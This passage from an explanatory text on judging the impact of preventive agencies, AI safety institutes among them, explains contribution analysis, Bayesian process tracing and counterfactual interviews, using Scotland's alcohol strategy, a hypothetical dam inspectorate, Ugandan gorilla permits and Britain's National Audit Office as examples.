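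The best collection of cases is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025) counts more than 1,200 incidents and near misses in it since its launch in November 2020. Detecting a 10% reduction would require more incidents than that in the unprotected group alone, and the recorded incidents range from pornographic deepfakes to rigged shopping searches. The database relies on journalism, so it overrepresents striking cases. It also misses harms that don't occur as separate events, such as students learning less because they depend on AI.

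Official reporting rules may eventually produce better counts, but they are new. In April 2026, Santoro listed European provisions due that August and requirements in several American states. Santoro judged that none of the efforts by Europe, the OECD or American health officials had solved the denominator problem.

Even a good rate would not show what an AI safety institute had achieved unless there was also a comparison group. A developer that repairs its model at an institute's request usually leaves no such group, because it repairs the model for every user at once. If it instead switched on the new safeguard for randomly chosen accounts first, the remaining accounts would serve as a comparison for a few weeks. Comparing developers is less promising because there are only a few at the frontier, and those that volunteer for testing may be the more careful ones, which is the same problem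 as with OSHA's voluntary scheme.

Fraud is common enough to study properly. Banks know how many payments they handle. A bank could give randomly chosen customers a warning about cloned voices, based on an institute's research, and compare their losses with those of other customers. The bank would not need to know which frauds involved AI, because a warning that works should reduce total fraud losses. Many victims never report fraud, which could distort the result. Criminals might also turn to the customers who had no warning, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

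Common security flaws in AI-written software would be easier still to measure. If an institute developed a check for one such flaw, researchers could offer it to a randomly chosen half of several thousand software projects and later scan all of them for the flaw. They would know how many projects were in each group, so they could calculate the share with the flaw, and the scan would find flaws that nobody had reported. This would measure flaws and not successful attacks, so the institute would still need an estimate of how often criminals exploit them.

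These methods don't work for the catastrophes that institutes most want to prevent, such as an AI system helping someone start an epidemic, because there are no such events to compare. Everyday AI incidents are a doubtful substitute, since Hoffmann finds that many of them involve single-purpose systems, while the institutes concentrate on the most capable general ones. A fall in the number of biased hiring tools, for example, would be very weak evidence about the risk of an epidemic. For catastrophic risks, an institute has to argue from individual cases, such as a dangerous flaw that a developer repaired.

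## Contribution analysis

An agency that argues from individual cases can usually show that it acted and that things then went well, but it also has to show that its action made a difference. Contribution analysis is a method for doing this without a comparison group. The evaluator writes out the theory of change, the steps by which the agency's work is supposed to reduce harm. They then check each step against evidence and examine rival explanations for the result.

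John Mayne developed contribution analysis while working at the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (textbook section *Contribution analysis*). Governments could often measure whether jobs or health had improved, but found it much harder to tell whether their programmes were responsible. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) traces the idea to a 1999 paper in which Mayne wanted to build a credible account from figures that programmes already collected. Mayne's *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001) was the first journal article to set out the steps. He still regarded experiments as the best way to establish cause, but by 2011 he was offering contribution analysis as an alternative for complicated programmes where experiments were impossible.

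### What a credible claim needs

TASO's *Contribution Analysis*, a guide from a British research centre for higher education, lists Mayne's four conditions for inferring that a programme contributed to a result:

- The programme has a plausible theory of change.
- Its staff carried out the planned activities.
- Evidence confirms that the expected steps occurred.
- The evaluator has examined other influences, and has either shown that they mattered little or acknowledged their part.

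Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire (2011), in *Contribution Analysis Applied*, report that Mayne later listed disproving alternative explanations as a separate, fifth condition.

### The six steps, with Scotland's alcohol strategy as the example

From 2008, the Scottish Government introduced measures to reduce deaths and illness from drinking. NHS Health Scotland's *Monitoring and Evaluating Scotland's Alcohol Strategy* (2016) judged them by the same four conditions. The evaluators did not number their steps, but their work fits Mayne's six steps.

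The first step is to set a question that evidence can answer. The evaluator finds out what decision the findings will inform and how sure the answer has to be, and asks whether a programme of this size could plausibly have made an important difference. Many evaluations skip this step and report good results without asking what caused them. The Scottish evaluators did ask about causes. According to Effectiveness Bank's *Monitoring and evaluating Scotland's alcohol strategy* (2016), one of their questions was "how and to what extent" the strategy had reduced harm. They never managed to determine the extent.

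**The second step is to write the theory of change.** The evaluator uses existing research and the accounts of people who know the programme to draw up a chain of expected results, noting the assumptions behind each link and what could break it. In Scotland, the measures were supposed to make alcohol less available and less affordable, change attitudes, and get more help to heavy drinkers. People would then drink less, and fewer would die. International research already supported the link between lower alcohol consumption and fewer deaths.

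Dybdal and colleagues warn that evaluators often write theories that are too simple, or that merely repeat what the programme's staff believe. Evaluators can also write the theory too late. NHS Health Scotland admits that it worked out only afterwards how the new licensing law might improve health, and improving health was not the law's main purpose.

**Step 3: gather the existing evidence.** The evaluator looks for evidence on results, on the assumptions and on outside influences, and ends up knowing which links have support. The Scottish evidence was uneven:

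| Measure | What the evaluators found | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | Pubs and shops obeyed new rules on promotions and display | Whether alcohol became less available |
| Brief advice from health staff | About 570,000 sessions in seven years, 145% of the target | Whether people drank less afterwards |
| Specialist treatment | Funding tripled and waiting times fell | Whether a larger share of dependent drinkers got help |
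| Ban on multi-buy discounts | Shop sales of alcohol fell by 2.6%, and of wine by 4.0% | Whether deaths fell as a result |
| Minimum price per unit | Not yet in force because of a legal challenge | Any effect |

It is easy to mistake an output for an outcome at this step. A count of half a million advice sessions measures how much health staff did, not whether anyone drank less. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace dangers for the American government, had the same trouble when it tried the method on two of its programmes. Downes, Novicki and Howard (2019) report in *Using the Contribution Analysis Approach to Evaluate Science Impact* that both review panels criticised the reliance on indirect measures, such as downloads of NIOSH guidance.

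The discount ban has the best evidence in the table because the evaluators could compare Scotland with England and Wales, where the ban did not apply and sales did not fall in the same way. Only the fall in wine sales is clear, since the 95% confidence interval for total shop sales runs from a 5.3% fall to a 0.2% rise. The best estimate for deaths was a 1% fall, with an interval from a 9% fall to a 7% rise. The people most likely to die from alcohol are the least likely to drink wine.

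In **Step 4**, the evaluator assembles the story of what the programme achieved and looks for weak points a sceptic would attack. In Scotland the obvious weakness was the timing. The rate of alcohol-related deaths fell by a third between 2003 and 2014, but it had peaked in 2003 for men and 2006 for women, before the strategy began, so something else must have started the decline. An evaluator who looked only at the years from 2009 might have credited the strategy with the whole fall in deaths over that period.

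The fifth step is to collect new evidence on the weak points, rather than on links that are already strong. NHS Health Scotland, for example, examined a series of rival explanations for the fall in deaths.

The evaluation largely ruled out several other explanations. Clinicians and other informants knew of no change in how doctors recorded deaths that was likely to have had a large effect. A review of earlier alcohol policy found no important difference between Scotland and England that could explain their different trends. Scotland's population had also become more ethnically diverse, and some of the growing groups tend not to drink. The evaluators recalculated the death rates for white people alone and concluded that this demographic change had made a very small contribution at most.

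The evaluators could not rule out two rival explanations for the fall in alcohol-related deaths. The first is that the incomes of the poorest Scots began to fall in the early 2000s, which made alcohol less affordable for the group with the most such deaths. A model based on this predicted about a third of the fall in men's deaths between 2001 and 2011. The second concerns people in poor areas who were of working age when Scottish industry declined in the 1980s. If many of them took to heavy drinking, deaths would have risen in the 1990s and then fallen as the group aged and died. The ages and home areas of those who died fit this explanation, but the evaluators had no data following individuals from the 1980s onwards.

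**Step 6: revise the story.** NHS Health Scotland concluded that the strategy had improved some of the earlier steps and "may be contributing" to the fall in deaths. It could not determine how much of the fall was due to the strategy and how much to the two remaining rival explanations. Its main evidence that the strategy had helped was that deaths fell much more steeply in Scotland than in England and Wales. This evidence is fairly weak because much of the Scottish fall came before the strategy, and because England also began paying family doctors to give brief advice in 2008, the same year as Scotland's programme.

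If falling incomes explain a third of the decline, the other two-thirds can't simply be credited to the strategy. The income model covers 2001 to 2011, and the strategy did not exist for most of that period. The remainder also includes every cause the model left out.

Scotland finally introduced its minimum price for alcohol on 1 May 2018. Public Health Scotland's *Evaluating the impact of MUP on sales based alcohol consumption in Scotland* measured the effect on sales with a controlled time series, which compares the change in a trend with the trend in a place the policy didn't affect. This method is better than contribution analysis when a policy starts on a known date in one place and someone is counting the results.

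### What it means to have contributed

Mayne later explained contribution using the idea of a causal package, a set of conditions that together are enough to produce a result. According to BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne*, a programme contributed if it was a necessary part of the package that brought about the change. The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who called such a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

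Suppose, for example, that a dam inspectorate's report revealed a weak spillway, the law allowed the inspectorate to order repairs, and the owner had the money to pay for them. Together these were enough to get the spillway rebuilt. The report alone was not enough, because an owner without money could not have acted on it. But it was a necessary part of the combination, because without it the inspectorate would not have known what repairs to order. The combination itself was not necessary, since an insurer might have found the same fault and forced the repair by threatening to cancel the owner's cover.

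A contribution can be real and still make almost no difference. If the insurer was going to send its threat a week later, the inspector's report helped get the spillway rebuilt, but the owner would have rebuilt it anyway. An agency that has shown it contributed still has to say what would have happened without it. Identifying the package does not show how to divide the credit either, because the owner's money was just as necessary as the report.

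### Objections and replies

An evaluator who starts from an agency's own account of how it prevents harm may end up just confirming it. NIOSH ran this risk because its programme staff assembled most of the evidence. They could not systematically interview outsiders, because federal approval for that usually takes 12 to 18 months and they had seven. Independent panels then scored the programmes by judging how well the evidence supported NIOSH's claims, but their job did not include investigating whether the claims were true.

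Mayne replied to his critics in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), arguing that a robust theory of change helps to avoid bias and that the opinions of the people involved are not central to reaching a conclusion. A detailed theory does help, because it commits the evaluator to steps that may turn out not to have happened. It helps much less if the evaluator looks only for evidence that those steps happened.

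The method can produce unwelcome findings. TASO describes an evaluation by Delahais and Toulemonde of two European Commission programmes meant to get citizens debating European issues. The evaluators tried to balance evidence for and against each expected contribution in 21 case studies, and found that the programmes had started no debate beyond their own small audience. The programme managers objected so strongly that the evaluators had to support several findings with more evidence or reword them, and the managers would probably have objected less to a favourable draft.

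Evaluators most often have to improvise when they examine rival explanations. Downes and colleagues note that earlier users had complained that contribution analysis does not specify how to do this. NIOSH included a section on rival explanations in each chapter of its evidence. One rival was a nursing association's campaign against workplace violence, launched at around the same time as NIOSH's own training for nurses. Acknowledging that the campaign may also have had an effect does not show whether the campaign or the training changed anything. Some evaluators do less. Nielsen and Lemire cite a suggestion by the evaluation scholar James McDavid that some published work is contribution analysis only in name.

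Several evaluators have tried to make this part of the method stricter. The Relevant Explanation Finder is a table in which the evaluator lists each rival explanation and rates how much influence it had and how certain that influence is. *Community health workers' involvement in mother–child care during the 1st year*, an evaluation of a health project in Burkina Faso, used it to examine why more women were attending check-ups after giving birth. Mayne and Barbara Befani proposed adding process tracing at step 5. In process tracing, the evaluator estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. They wanted evaluators to test the rival explanations in this way as well as the programme.

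These checks are useful, but they take time. Delahais and Toulemonde, quoted by Nielsen and Lemire, say they cannot promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. An agency that claims 50 successes would do better to let someone else choose three for it to examine properly than to write a paragraph on each of the 50.

Mayne also argues in his 2019 article that outside factors play only a limited role in establishing that a programme contributed. This is reasonable if the question is only whether the programme contributed at all. Falling incomes do not rule out an effect of Scotland's discount ban on drinking, since both could have reduced it. But anyone who wants to know how many deaths the ban prevented has to know what effect the other causes had.

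Contribution analysis has never been good at measuring how much a program contributed. Dybdal and colleagues found nothing about the size of a contribution in Mayne's first two versions of the method. The 2011 version distinguished three levels of analysis, but these describe how far along the causal chain the evidence reaches, not how large the effect was. Mayne often advised evaluators to rephrase the question of how much a program contributed. He also worked with Giel Ton and others on scores that rank causes by importance, but these don't give each cause a percentage share of the credit.

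### When the outcome is an absence

Since an uneventful year proves so little, a preventive agency has to rest its case on the earlier links in its theory of change.

Mayne distinguishes three levels of contribution analysis. The least demanding shows only that the agency delivered its outputs, and relies on earlier research for everything after that. This is enough for a vaccination programme, because we know from previous programmes that vaccinated people become immune. The middle level, which Mayne called direct influence, also requires evidence that the agency helped change the behaviour of the people it deals with. The most demanding level extends the analysis to the final outcomes, as NHS Health Scotland tried to do with deaths.

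NIOSH chose the middle level. For example, its researchers developed a coal dust monitor that shows miners during a shift how much dangerous dust they are breathing. Manufacturers began selling it, and the federal mine safety regulator made it compulsory in coal mines from February 2017. Early data and reports from mines indicated that miners were using the readings to move to cleaner air or adjust the ventilation. The obvious alternative explanation was that the regulator and the mining companies brought about these changes. Downes and colleagues accept that both were important, but judge that the changes would probably have been impossible without NIOSH's work, or at least would have come later.

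NIOSH deserves far less credit if a manufacturer would have built a similar monitor two years later than if nobody would have. The evidence that miners use the device does not show which would have happened. NIOSH did not try to count the cases of lung disease it had prevented.

For most preventive agencies, contribution analysis can at most support the claim that the agency's work was a necessary part of what led someone to act, and that earlier research shows such actions reduce the danger. Measuring how much the risk fell requires a separate estimate.

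An AI safety institute could make the same kind of case about a flaw that a developer fixed after reading the institute's report, but it would have much less earlier research to support the final claim that the fix prevented harm.

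## Process tracing

Contribution analysis has no rule for how much a particular letter or interview should count. Process tracing compares how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and counts the evidence only to the extent that the two probabilities differ.

A single case can support a causal claim because causes leave evidence. *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* (Befani, 2021) compares this reasoning to medical diagnosis. A doctor can diagnose measles in one child without finding an otherwise identical healthy child, because few other illnesses produce the same rash. But the doctor knows what the rash means from earlier patients, and an evaluator needs similar background knowledge about how organisations make decisions and what they write down.

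Suppose the dam inspectorate warns an owner in a March 2026 report that the spillway is weak, and the owner starts rebuilding it in September. The inspectorate claims that its report prompted the work.

### The four tests

Evaluators sort evidence into four kinds of test, with names that come from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The percentages here are invented:

| Test | Evidence in the dam case | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
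|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The owner thanks the inspectorate in a speech | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | The owner received the report before approving the work | 99% | 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | The chief engineer emailed the board to ask for money because of the report | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | The owner must by law record why it began each large project, and the entry for the spillway cites the report | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

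A straw in the wind is evidence that is only slightly more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. For example, an owner's thanks to an inspector is weak evidence that the inspection prevented harm, because owners thank inspectors out of politeness.

A hoop test looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true, but could easily exist even if it were false. The report can't have prompted a decision that the owner had already made, so an approval that predates the report casts serious doubt on the claim. Passing the test proves little, since many owners receive reports and then act for other reasons.

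A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false. The engineer's email strongly supports the claim, but its absence would weaken the claim only slightly, because most engineers would have telephoned or raised the matter at a meeting instead. Doubly decisive evidence is very likely if the claim is true and very unlikely if it is false, so the evaluator learns a lot whether or not it is found. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely have such evidence.

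Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, states the same tests as logical rules. A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, and passing a smoking-gun test is enough to affirm it. Using probabilities is more realistic, because letters can be misdated and engineers can exaggerate. It also shows that the same type of document can serve as a different test at different companies. A written reason for the work is a smoking gun at a company that keeps patchy records, but it is doubly decisive at one that must record every reason by law.

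### Adding up the evidence

Once the evaluator has the ratios, Bayes' rule gives the confidence they justify:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evaluator looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose experience with similar dams suggests a prior probability of 30%, or odds of 0.43 (30 to 70). The owner's engineer then says in an interview that nobody had examined the spillway for ten years before the report. The evaluator thinks this remark is 80% likely if the report prompted the work and 20% likely if it didn't, a ratio of 4. The owner's files also show that it asked builders for quotations in the week after receiving the report. This is 50% likely if the report prompted the work and 10% likely if it didn't, a ratio of 5. The posterior odds are 0.43 × 4 × 5, or about 8.6 to 1, which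 is a probability of 90%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Whether the evaluator assumes the claim is true or false, finding one piece must not change the chance of finding the other.

Suppose we replace the request for quotations with a second remark by the same engineer, who says that the report persuaded the board. This remark might also deserve a ratio of 5 if it came from a stranger. But an engineer who wants to please the inspectorate would probably make both remarks whether or not they were true. Given the first remark, the second might be 90% likely if the claim is true and 60% likely if it is false, so its ratio is only 1.5. The odds are then 0.43 × 4 × 1.5, or about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 72%.

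A result of 90% means that the inspectorate's claim is probably true, not that the inspectorate deserves 90% of the credit. Befani and Mayne likewise say in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that their procedure raises confidence that a programme had an impact but does not measure the impact.

The arithmetic is worth doing because people are bad at estimating the result. Befani describes an experiment with two bags, one holding 700 red balls and 300 blue, the other 300 red and 700 blue. People picked a bag without knowing which it was and drew 12 balls, returning each one before drawing the next. Those who drew eight reds and four blues put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at 70% on average, but the correct figure is 97%.

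### Why prevention is a special case

Because quiet years are such weak evidence, the evaluator looks instead at the owner's records of its decision to rebuild the spillway. Those records can help show whether the report prompted the work, but not whether the old spillway was dangerous. If an evaluator is 90% sure that the report prompted the work, and engineers are 70% sure that the work made the dam safer, confidence that the report made the dam safer is only 63%, assuming the two judgements are independent. Even if they aren't, it can't exceed 70% without better engineering evidence, however many more emails from the owner the evaluator finds.

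The owner must also have been free to decide otherwise. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* quotes the political scientists Ricks and Liu, who argue that there was no real choice if no other outcome was plausible. If a new law required every owner to rebuild such spillways by the end of 2026, the inspectorate could find many emails about its report even if the report had changed nothing except perhaps the month in which the work was done.

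Most preventive agencies want credit for more than prompting a repair. The inspectorate wants to claim that, without its report, the owner would have waited until at least 2031. The engineer's email is much weaker evidence for this, because an owner that had planned to rebuild in 2027 might have sent the same email to get the money a year early. If the email is 30% likely when the owner would have waited and 15% likely when the owner wouldn't have, its likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 2.

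Better evidence would be a five-year budget that the owner approved in January 2026, two months before the report, with no money for the spillway. Such a budget might be 90% likely if the owner would have waited until 2031 and 20% likely if it would have rebuilt sooner, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Evaluators therefore need to decide exactly what they are claiming before they rate evidence, or they may use a high ratio for a modest claim to support a much stronger claim.

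### Stating the rival claims

"They would have repaired it anyway" is too vague to test. A testable version is that the owner's engineers found the weakness in 2025 and would have rebuilt the spillway by the end of 2027. If that is true, there should be a survey from 2025 and perhaps a draft budget. "Someone else told them" could become "The insurer threatened in February to cancel the owner's cover unless it rebuilt the spillway." If that is true, there should be a letter, and probably signs of alarm in the finance department.

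Befani gives a published example from Britain, where the government held two special auctions to encourage firms to offer flexible electricity capacity. Evaluators asked whether the second auction had led firms to offer more capacity in the main market later. One claim was that taking part had made the main market seem less risky to firms. The rival claim, for newcomers, was that they would have entered the main market at the same level anyway because of other changes. The evaluators specified in advance what a firm would have to say in an interview to support each claim. They rated such statements as doubly decisive, which seems generous, because people can misremember what they would have done.

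The rival explanations also determine how likely the evidence is if the claim is false. The 10% for the dam owner's prompt request for quotations is a weighted average. Suppose that, if the inspectorate's claim is false, there is an 80% chance that the owner was following its own plan and a 20% chance that it was responding to the insurer. If it was following its own plan, the timing was a coincidence, which had a 5% chance. If it was responding to the insurer, the timing had a 30% chance, because the insurer's threat came at about the same time as the report. The average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%. An evaluator who forgot the insurer would have used 5%, doubled the ratio from 5 to 10, and ended up about 94% confident instead of 90%.

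The report and the insurer's letter may both have influenced the board. Befani therefore tests each claim against the possibility that it is false, so the evaluator does not have to choose between them.

Some rival explanations fail quickly. Deforestation in part of the Brazilian Amazon fell sharply between 2008 and 2011, after the government tightened enforcement and restricted credit, and slaughterhouses agreed not to buy cattle from ranchers who cleared forest illegally. A rival explanation was that falling beef prices had made clearing land less profitable. If so, deforestation should have risen and fallen with beef prices, but from 2005 to 2019 the two tended to move in opposite directions. Befani treats this as a failed hoop test and puts the chance that beef prices contributed substantially at about 2%. That is probably too low, because a pattern over 15 years is only loose evidence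 about what caused a three-year fall.

### When a missing document counts

A missing document counts against a claim if the evaluator would have expected to find it. This depends on whether anyone would have written it and whether the evaluator would have seen it. *Qualitative Methods*, a handbook on policy evaluation, says evaluators who don't find evidence they expected should ask whether they had full access to the records and whether their sources might be hiding something.

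One rival claim is that the owner had already planned to rebuild the spillway. An evaluator who can read every budget paper from 2025 might have a 95% chance of finding the plan if it existed. Finding nothing is then 5% likely if the claim is true and practically certain if it is false, so the odds of the claim fall by a factor of 20. If the owner instead chooses which papers to hand over, the evaluator might have only a 20% chance of seeing the plan. Finding nothing would then be 80% likely even if the plan existed, so the odds would fall by only a fifth.

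People are also more likely to hide documents that would damage them. An owner that knew in 2025 that its spillway was weak, and left a city at risk for a year, has a strong reason not to produce the survey. The inspectorate would therefore be unwise to treat a missing survey as proof that the owner didn't know about the weakness.

### A published example: gorilla permits in Uganda

Tourists pay for a permit to see the mountain gorillas in Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park, and the Uganda Wildlife Authority shares part of the fee with local people. In October 2014 its board approved raising that share from $5 to $10 per permit. The Uganda Poverty and Conservation Learning Group, a network led by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), had lobbied for this increase. Its research had linked illegal activity in the park to local anger about how the authority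 shared the money. According to IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda*, an internal team evaluated whether the network had influenced the decision, and Befani advised on the method.

Befani later used the case to demonstrate the arithmetic. The central claim is that the network contributed to the decision by influencing its content and perhaps its timing. She starts from a prior of 50% and rates four pieces of evidence:

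| Evidence | Chance if the network contributed | Chance if it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails or minutes in which people discussed the network's research | 77% | 28% | 2.8 |
| A letter from the network asking for the rise from $5 to $10 | 50% | 15% | 3.3 |
| No sign of other research with similar conclusions | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Board minutes in which a member of the network proposed the change | 60% | 5% | 12 |

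The ratios multiply to 165, which raises confidence in the claim from 50% to 99.4%. The same method lowers confidence in the rival claim, that the authority relied on somebody else's research, from 50% to about 1%.

The 99.4% is too high, mainly because of the board minutes. The network's member already had a seat at the authority and could easily have proposed a popular change that the board was going to make anyway. The board had its own reasons to act. In IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), Befani says that pressure from local people was particularly high because the full gorilla fee had just gone up. If the chance of such minutes without the network's influence was 20% instead of 5%, their ratio falls from 12 to 3, the total falls to about 41, and confidence falls to 97.6%.

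Befani also tests the claim that the board was considering a similar change before the lobbying began, but had not worked out the details or realised how urgent it was. She puts the chance of finding written evidence of this at 50% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, so finding it would raise the claim's probability from 50% to 83%. The network could still have contributed by supplying the $10 figure or speeding up the decision, but it would deserve much less credit than if the board had never thought of raising the payment.

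She was more cautious in the 2017 interview, telling IIED that confidence in some parts of the claim was not very high because the evaluators had been unable to talk to people who might have given them stronger evidence. This had affected confidence in the claim as a whole, she said. The network probably did influence the decision, and the evidence for that is good, but it doesn't justify 99.4% confidence.

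### Invented numbers

Critics can fairly say that the 99.4% figure is based on guesses and is more precise than they justify. Nobody can calculate the 5%, for example, without records of thousands of Ugandan board meetings, which don't exist. But an evaluator who calls the minutes "strong evidence" is making a similar judgement without giving a number that others can dispute.

Using ranges instead of single figures shows how uncertain the result is. In the dam case, the prior might be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the first ratio from 2 to 6, and the second from 2 to 8. The lowest values together give a probability of 50%, and the highest give 97%. That range is a much less impressive finding than "90%", but it may be all the evidence can support. Befani lets evaluators rate evidence in words that stand for ranges. For example, "high confidence" that the evidence would appear if the claim were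 true means 85–95%, and "reasonable certainty" that it wouldn't appear otherwise means a 1–5% chance that it would. With a prior of 50%, these ratings give a result between 94% and 99%.

The range hardly matters when the evidence is strong enough. In an evaluation in Jordan, Befani and a colleague found 650 words of a brief by aid researchers copied almost exactly into the city of Amman's resilience strategy. They put the chance of that much copying at 1% if the brief had influenced the strategy and 0.001% if it hadn't. That ratio of 1,000 gives a 99.9% probability that the brief had influenced the strategy. If the 0.001% estimate were ten times too low, the probability would still be 99%.

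Evaluators who want a claim to be true tend to underestimate how likely the evidence would be if it were false, and outside raters help with this. Befani suggests treating low estimates of that probability with suspicion when whoever commissioned the evaluation hopes for a favourable result. The inspectorate could describe each document to several engineers and company secretaries from other firms and ask how likely it would be to be found if the claim were true and if it were false, before telling them whether anyone had found it. If one rater's figures give a ratio of 12 and another's give 3, the evaluator should publish results for both.

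Fixing the ratios before opening the files also stops evaluators from counting a document as strong support if they find it but ignoring its absence if they don't. If an email is more likely to turn up when the claim is true, not finding it must count at least slightly against the claim. TASO likewise reports advice to set out the hypotheses and the alternative outcomes before collecting data.

In practice, evaluators may have to revise a claim as they investigate. The Amman evaluators began with the claim that a published toolkit for studying cities in crisis had influenced the city's strategy. They then discovered that the toolkit had come out a month after the strategy, so the claim failed its hoop test. When they found that researchers had worked from a draft of the toolkit, they changed the claim to say so. If the new claim was right, the researchers' interview questions would resemble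 the draft, and 11 of the 15 sets of questions contained text that seemed to come straight from it. An evaluator who revises a claim should test it with evidence that did not suggest the revision, because otherwise the revision may only be a way to rescue a failed theory.

### Evidence that overlaps

Ten people who heard the same story from the same director provide little more evidence than one of them would. But an evaluator who multiplies ten ratios of 2 will get a combined ratio of 1,024. The safest approach is to treat everything from one source as a single piece of evidence, or to rate each new piece given what the evaluator has already found, as with the engineer's second remark.

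Befani also offers a shortcut for partly overlapping evidence, which halves the gap between how likely a piece of evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false, before multiplying. Suppose one piece of evidence is 30% likely if the claim is true and 40% likely if it is false, while another is 60% and 20% likely. If the two are independent, together they raise confidence in the claim from 50% to 69%. If they overlap, the second piece's figures become 50% and 30%, and confidence rises only to about 55%. Halving the gap again brings it down to 49%. There is no strong reason to halve the gap rather than cut it by a third, so the shortcut is best used to check whether a conclusion still holds if the evidence overlaps to some degree.

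One round of halving, applied to the three weaker pieces of evidence in Uganda, lowers the original 99.4% to 97.6%. Adding the more sceptical reading of the board minutes lowers it to 91%, and also starting from a prior of 30% instead of 50% lowers it to 81%. Each change looks modest on its own, but together they lower the probability by about 18 percentage points.

Overlap does not always weaken a case. If a claim is true, finding one honest witness makes finding another more likely, and simple multiplication can then understate the evidence. Overlap is most dangerous when the claim is false and people have a reason to agree on a story. Befani points out that staff may coordinate their answers more carefully when their programme has failed than when it has worked.

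### Picking the successes

The Ugandan network chose the gorilla decision for evaluation because it thought it was an example of good practice, so even a perfect evaluation would reveal little about the network's other efforts.

Choosing cases this way also makes the evidence within them look stronger than it is. Suppose 20 owners repaired their dams after receiving reports, and none did so because of the inspectorate. If each file has a 2% chance of containing a misleading email like the chief engineer's, the chance that at least one of the 20 files contains one is about one in three. An inspectorate that searches all its files and presents the best one may therefore find a smoking gun even though it prompted none of the repairs. A ratio of 15 is right only if somebody chose the file without knowing what was in it.

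The inspectorate should therefore list every warning it gave, including those that owners ignored, and let an outsider draw cases from the list at random. This would also give later evaluators a better prior. Befani uses 50% when she wants the conclusion to depend only on the evidence, but 50% is a strong assumption if most owners would have made their repairs anyway. With a combined ratio of 20, a prior of 50% gives a posterior of 95%, while a prior of 10% gives 69%.

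## Asking the decision-makers what they would have done

The owner of a weak dam is better placed than anyone to say what it would have done without the inspectorate's report. Its files show what it planned and when the plan changed, but they rarely record what the board would have decided otherwise. An evaluator can ask the directors this directly, but their answers are easily distorted because directors want to look competent and stay on good terms with the inspectorate, and they forget things.

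### What to ask, and in what order

For the spillway that the owner began rebuilding after the inspectorate's report of March 2026, the interview could go like this:

1. What major work on the dam had you planned at the start of 2026, and for which years?
2. Which of those plans changed during the year, and when?
3. What led to each change?
4. Who raised the condition of the spillway with you, inside or outside the company, and in what order?
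5. Suppose the inspectorate had never sent its report. What would you have done about the spillway, and by when?
6. Which budgets, minutes or emails from the time would show this?

The interviewer doesn't mention the inspectorate until the fifth question. Opening with "Did the inspectorate's report lead you to rebuild?" invites a polite yes, and a director who has said yes will tend to fit the rest of the story to it. A director who brings up the report unprompted gives better evidence of its influence. One who brings up the insurer instead offers a rival explanation that the inspectorate may not have known about.

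The first four questions are about things that happened, so the evaluator can check the answers. The fifth asks for a guess. Directors know what they had planned, but not whether the plan would have survived a bad year for revenue. Their guess should also include a date. If the insurer had also complained, the owner might truthfully say of each warning that they would have acted without it. The evaluator should therefore ask what the owner would have done without the insurer's letter, and then without either warning.

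It helps to hold separate interviews with the chief engineer, the finance director and a board member who opposed the spending. Former employees are worth interviewing too, since they have less to lose by being frank. Evaluators can then use process tracing to decide how much weight to give the testimony.

### Interviewers who don't know the client

The Qualitative Impact Protocol, which researchers at the University of Bath developed for evaluating aid projects, goes further than naming the agency late in the interview. Where possible, neither interviewers nor interviewees know which project is being evaluated. The interviewers ask what has changed in broad areas of life, such as income or food, over a set period, and why. Analysts who know the project then sort the reasons people gave into those that mention the project, those that fit its theory of change without mentioning it, and those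 unrelated to it.

To adapt this to dams, an outside firm could hire interviewers for a study of how owners decide on major repairs. They would visit owners who had received a warning and others who had not. The interviewers would not know that the inspectorate was the client, so they could not steer owners towards crediting it.

Blinding works less well with a handful of executives than with hundreds of farming households. An owner that received one serious warning this year may well guess who is asking. An interviewer who doesn't know about the report can't ask about it, and a director may not mention it because it seems too obvious. A second interviewer who has read the file should therefore follow up after the first account is recorded. The directors also have to agree to take part without knowing the sponsor, and a company lawyer may not allow that.

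### How Britain's auditors claim credit

Auditors face the same problem as dam inspectors, since much of their value lies in preventing governments from wasting money. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) audits more than 400 sets of government accounts a year and publishes about 60 reports on whether public spending was good value. It has the most detailed official rules for claiming credit. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the NAO's work produced financial benefits of £2,617 million in 2025, or about £24 for every £1 it spent.

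A benefit can be money saved or raised, better efficiency, or a gain to somebody else, such as households paying lower bills. To enter the total, it has to satisfy five principles:

- Causation: a causal link connects the NAO's work to the benefit.
- Realisation: the benefit has already occurred, in the year of the report or earlier.
- Valuation: reliable evidence and a sound method support the figure, and the NAO subtracts any significant costs of making the change that it can measure.
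- Attribution: the NAO claims only a share that reflects its contribution.
- Validation: someone senior enough at the audited body confirms that the data and calculations are reasonable.

If other influences were also at work, the NAO chooses one of three standard shares:

| Share claimed | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 100% | The NAO's work led the body to act when it would not otherwise have acted |
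| 50% | The NAO encouraged the body to act, though it may already have known of the problem and intended to act |
| 25% | The NAO reinforced work already under way and gave it extra momentum |

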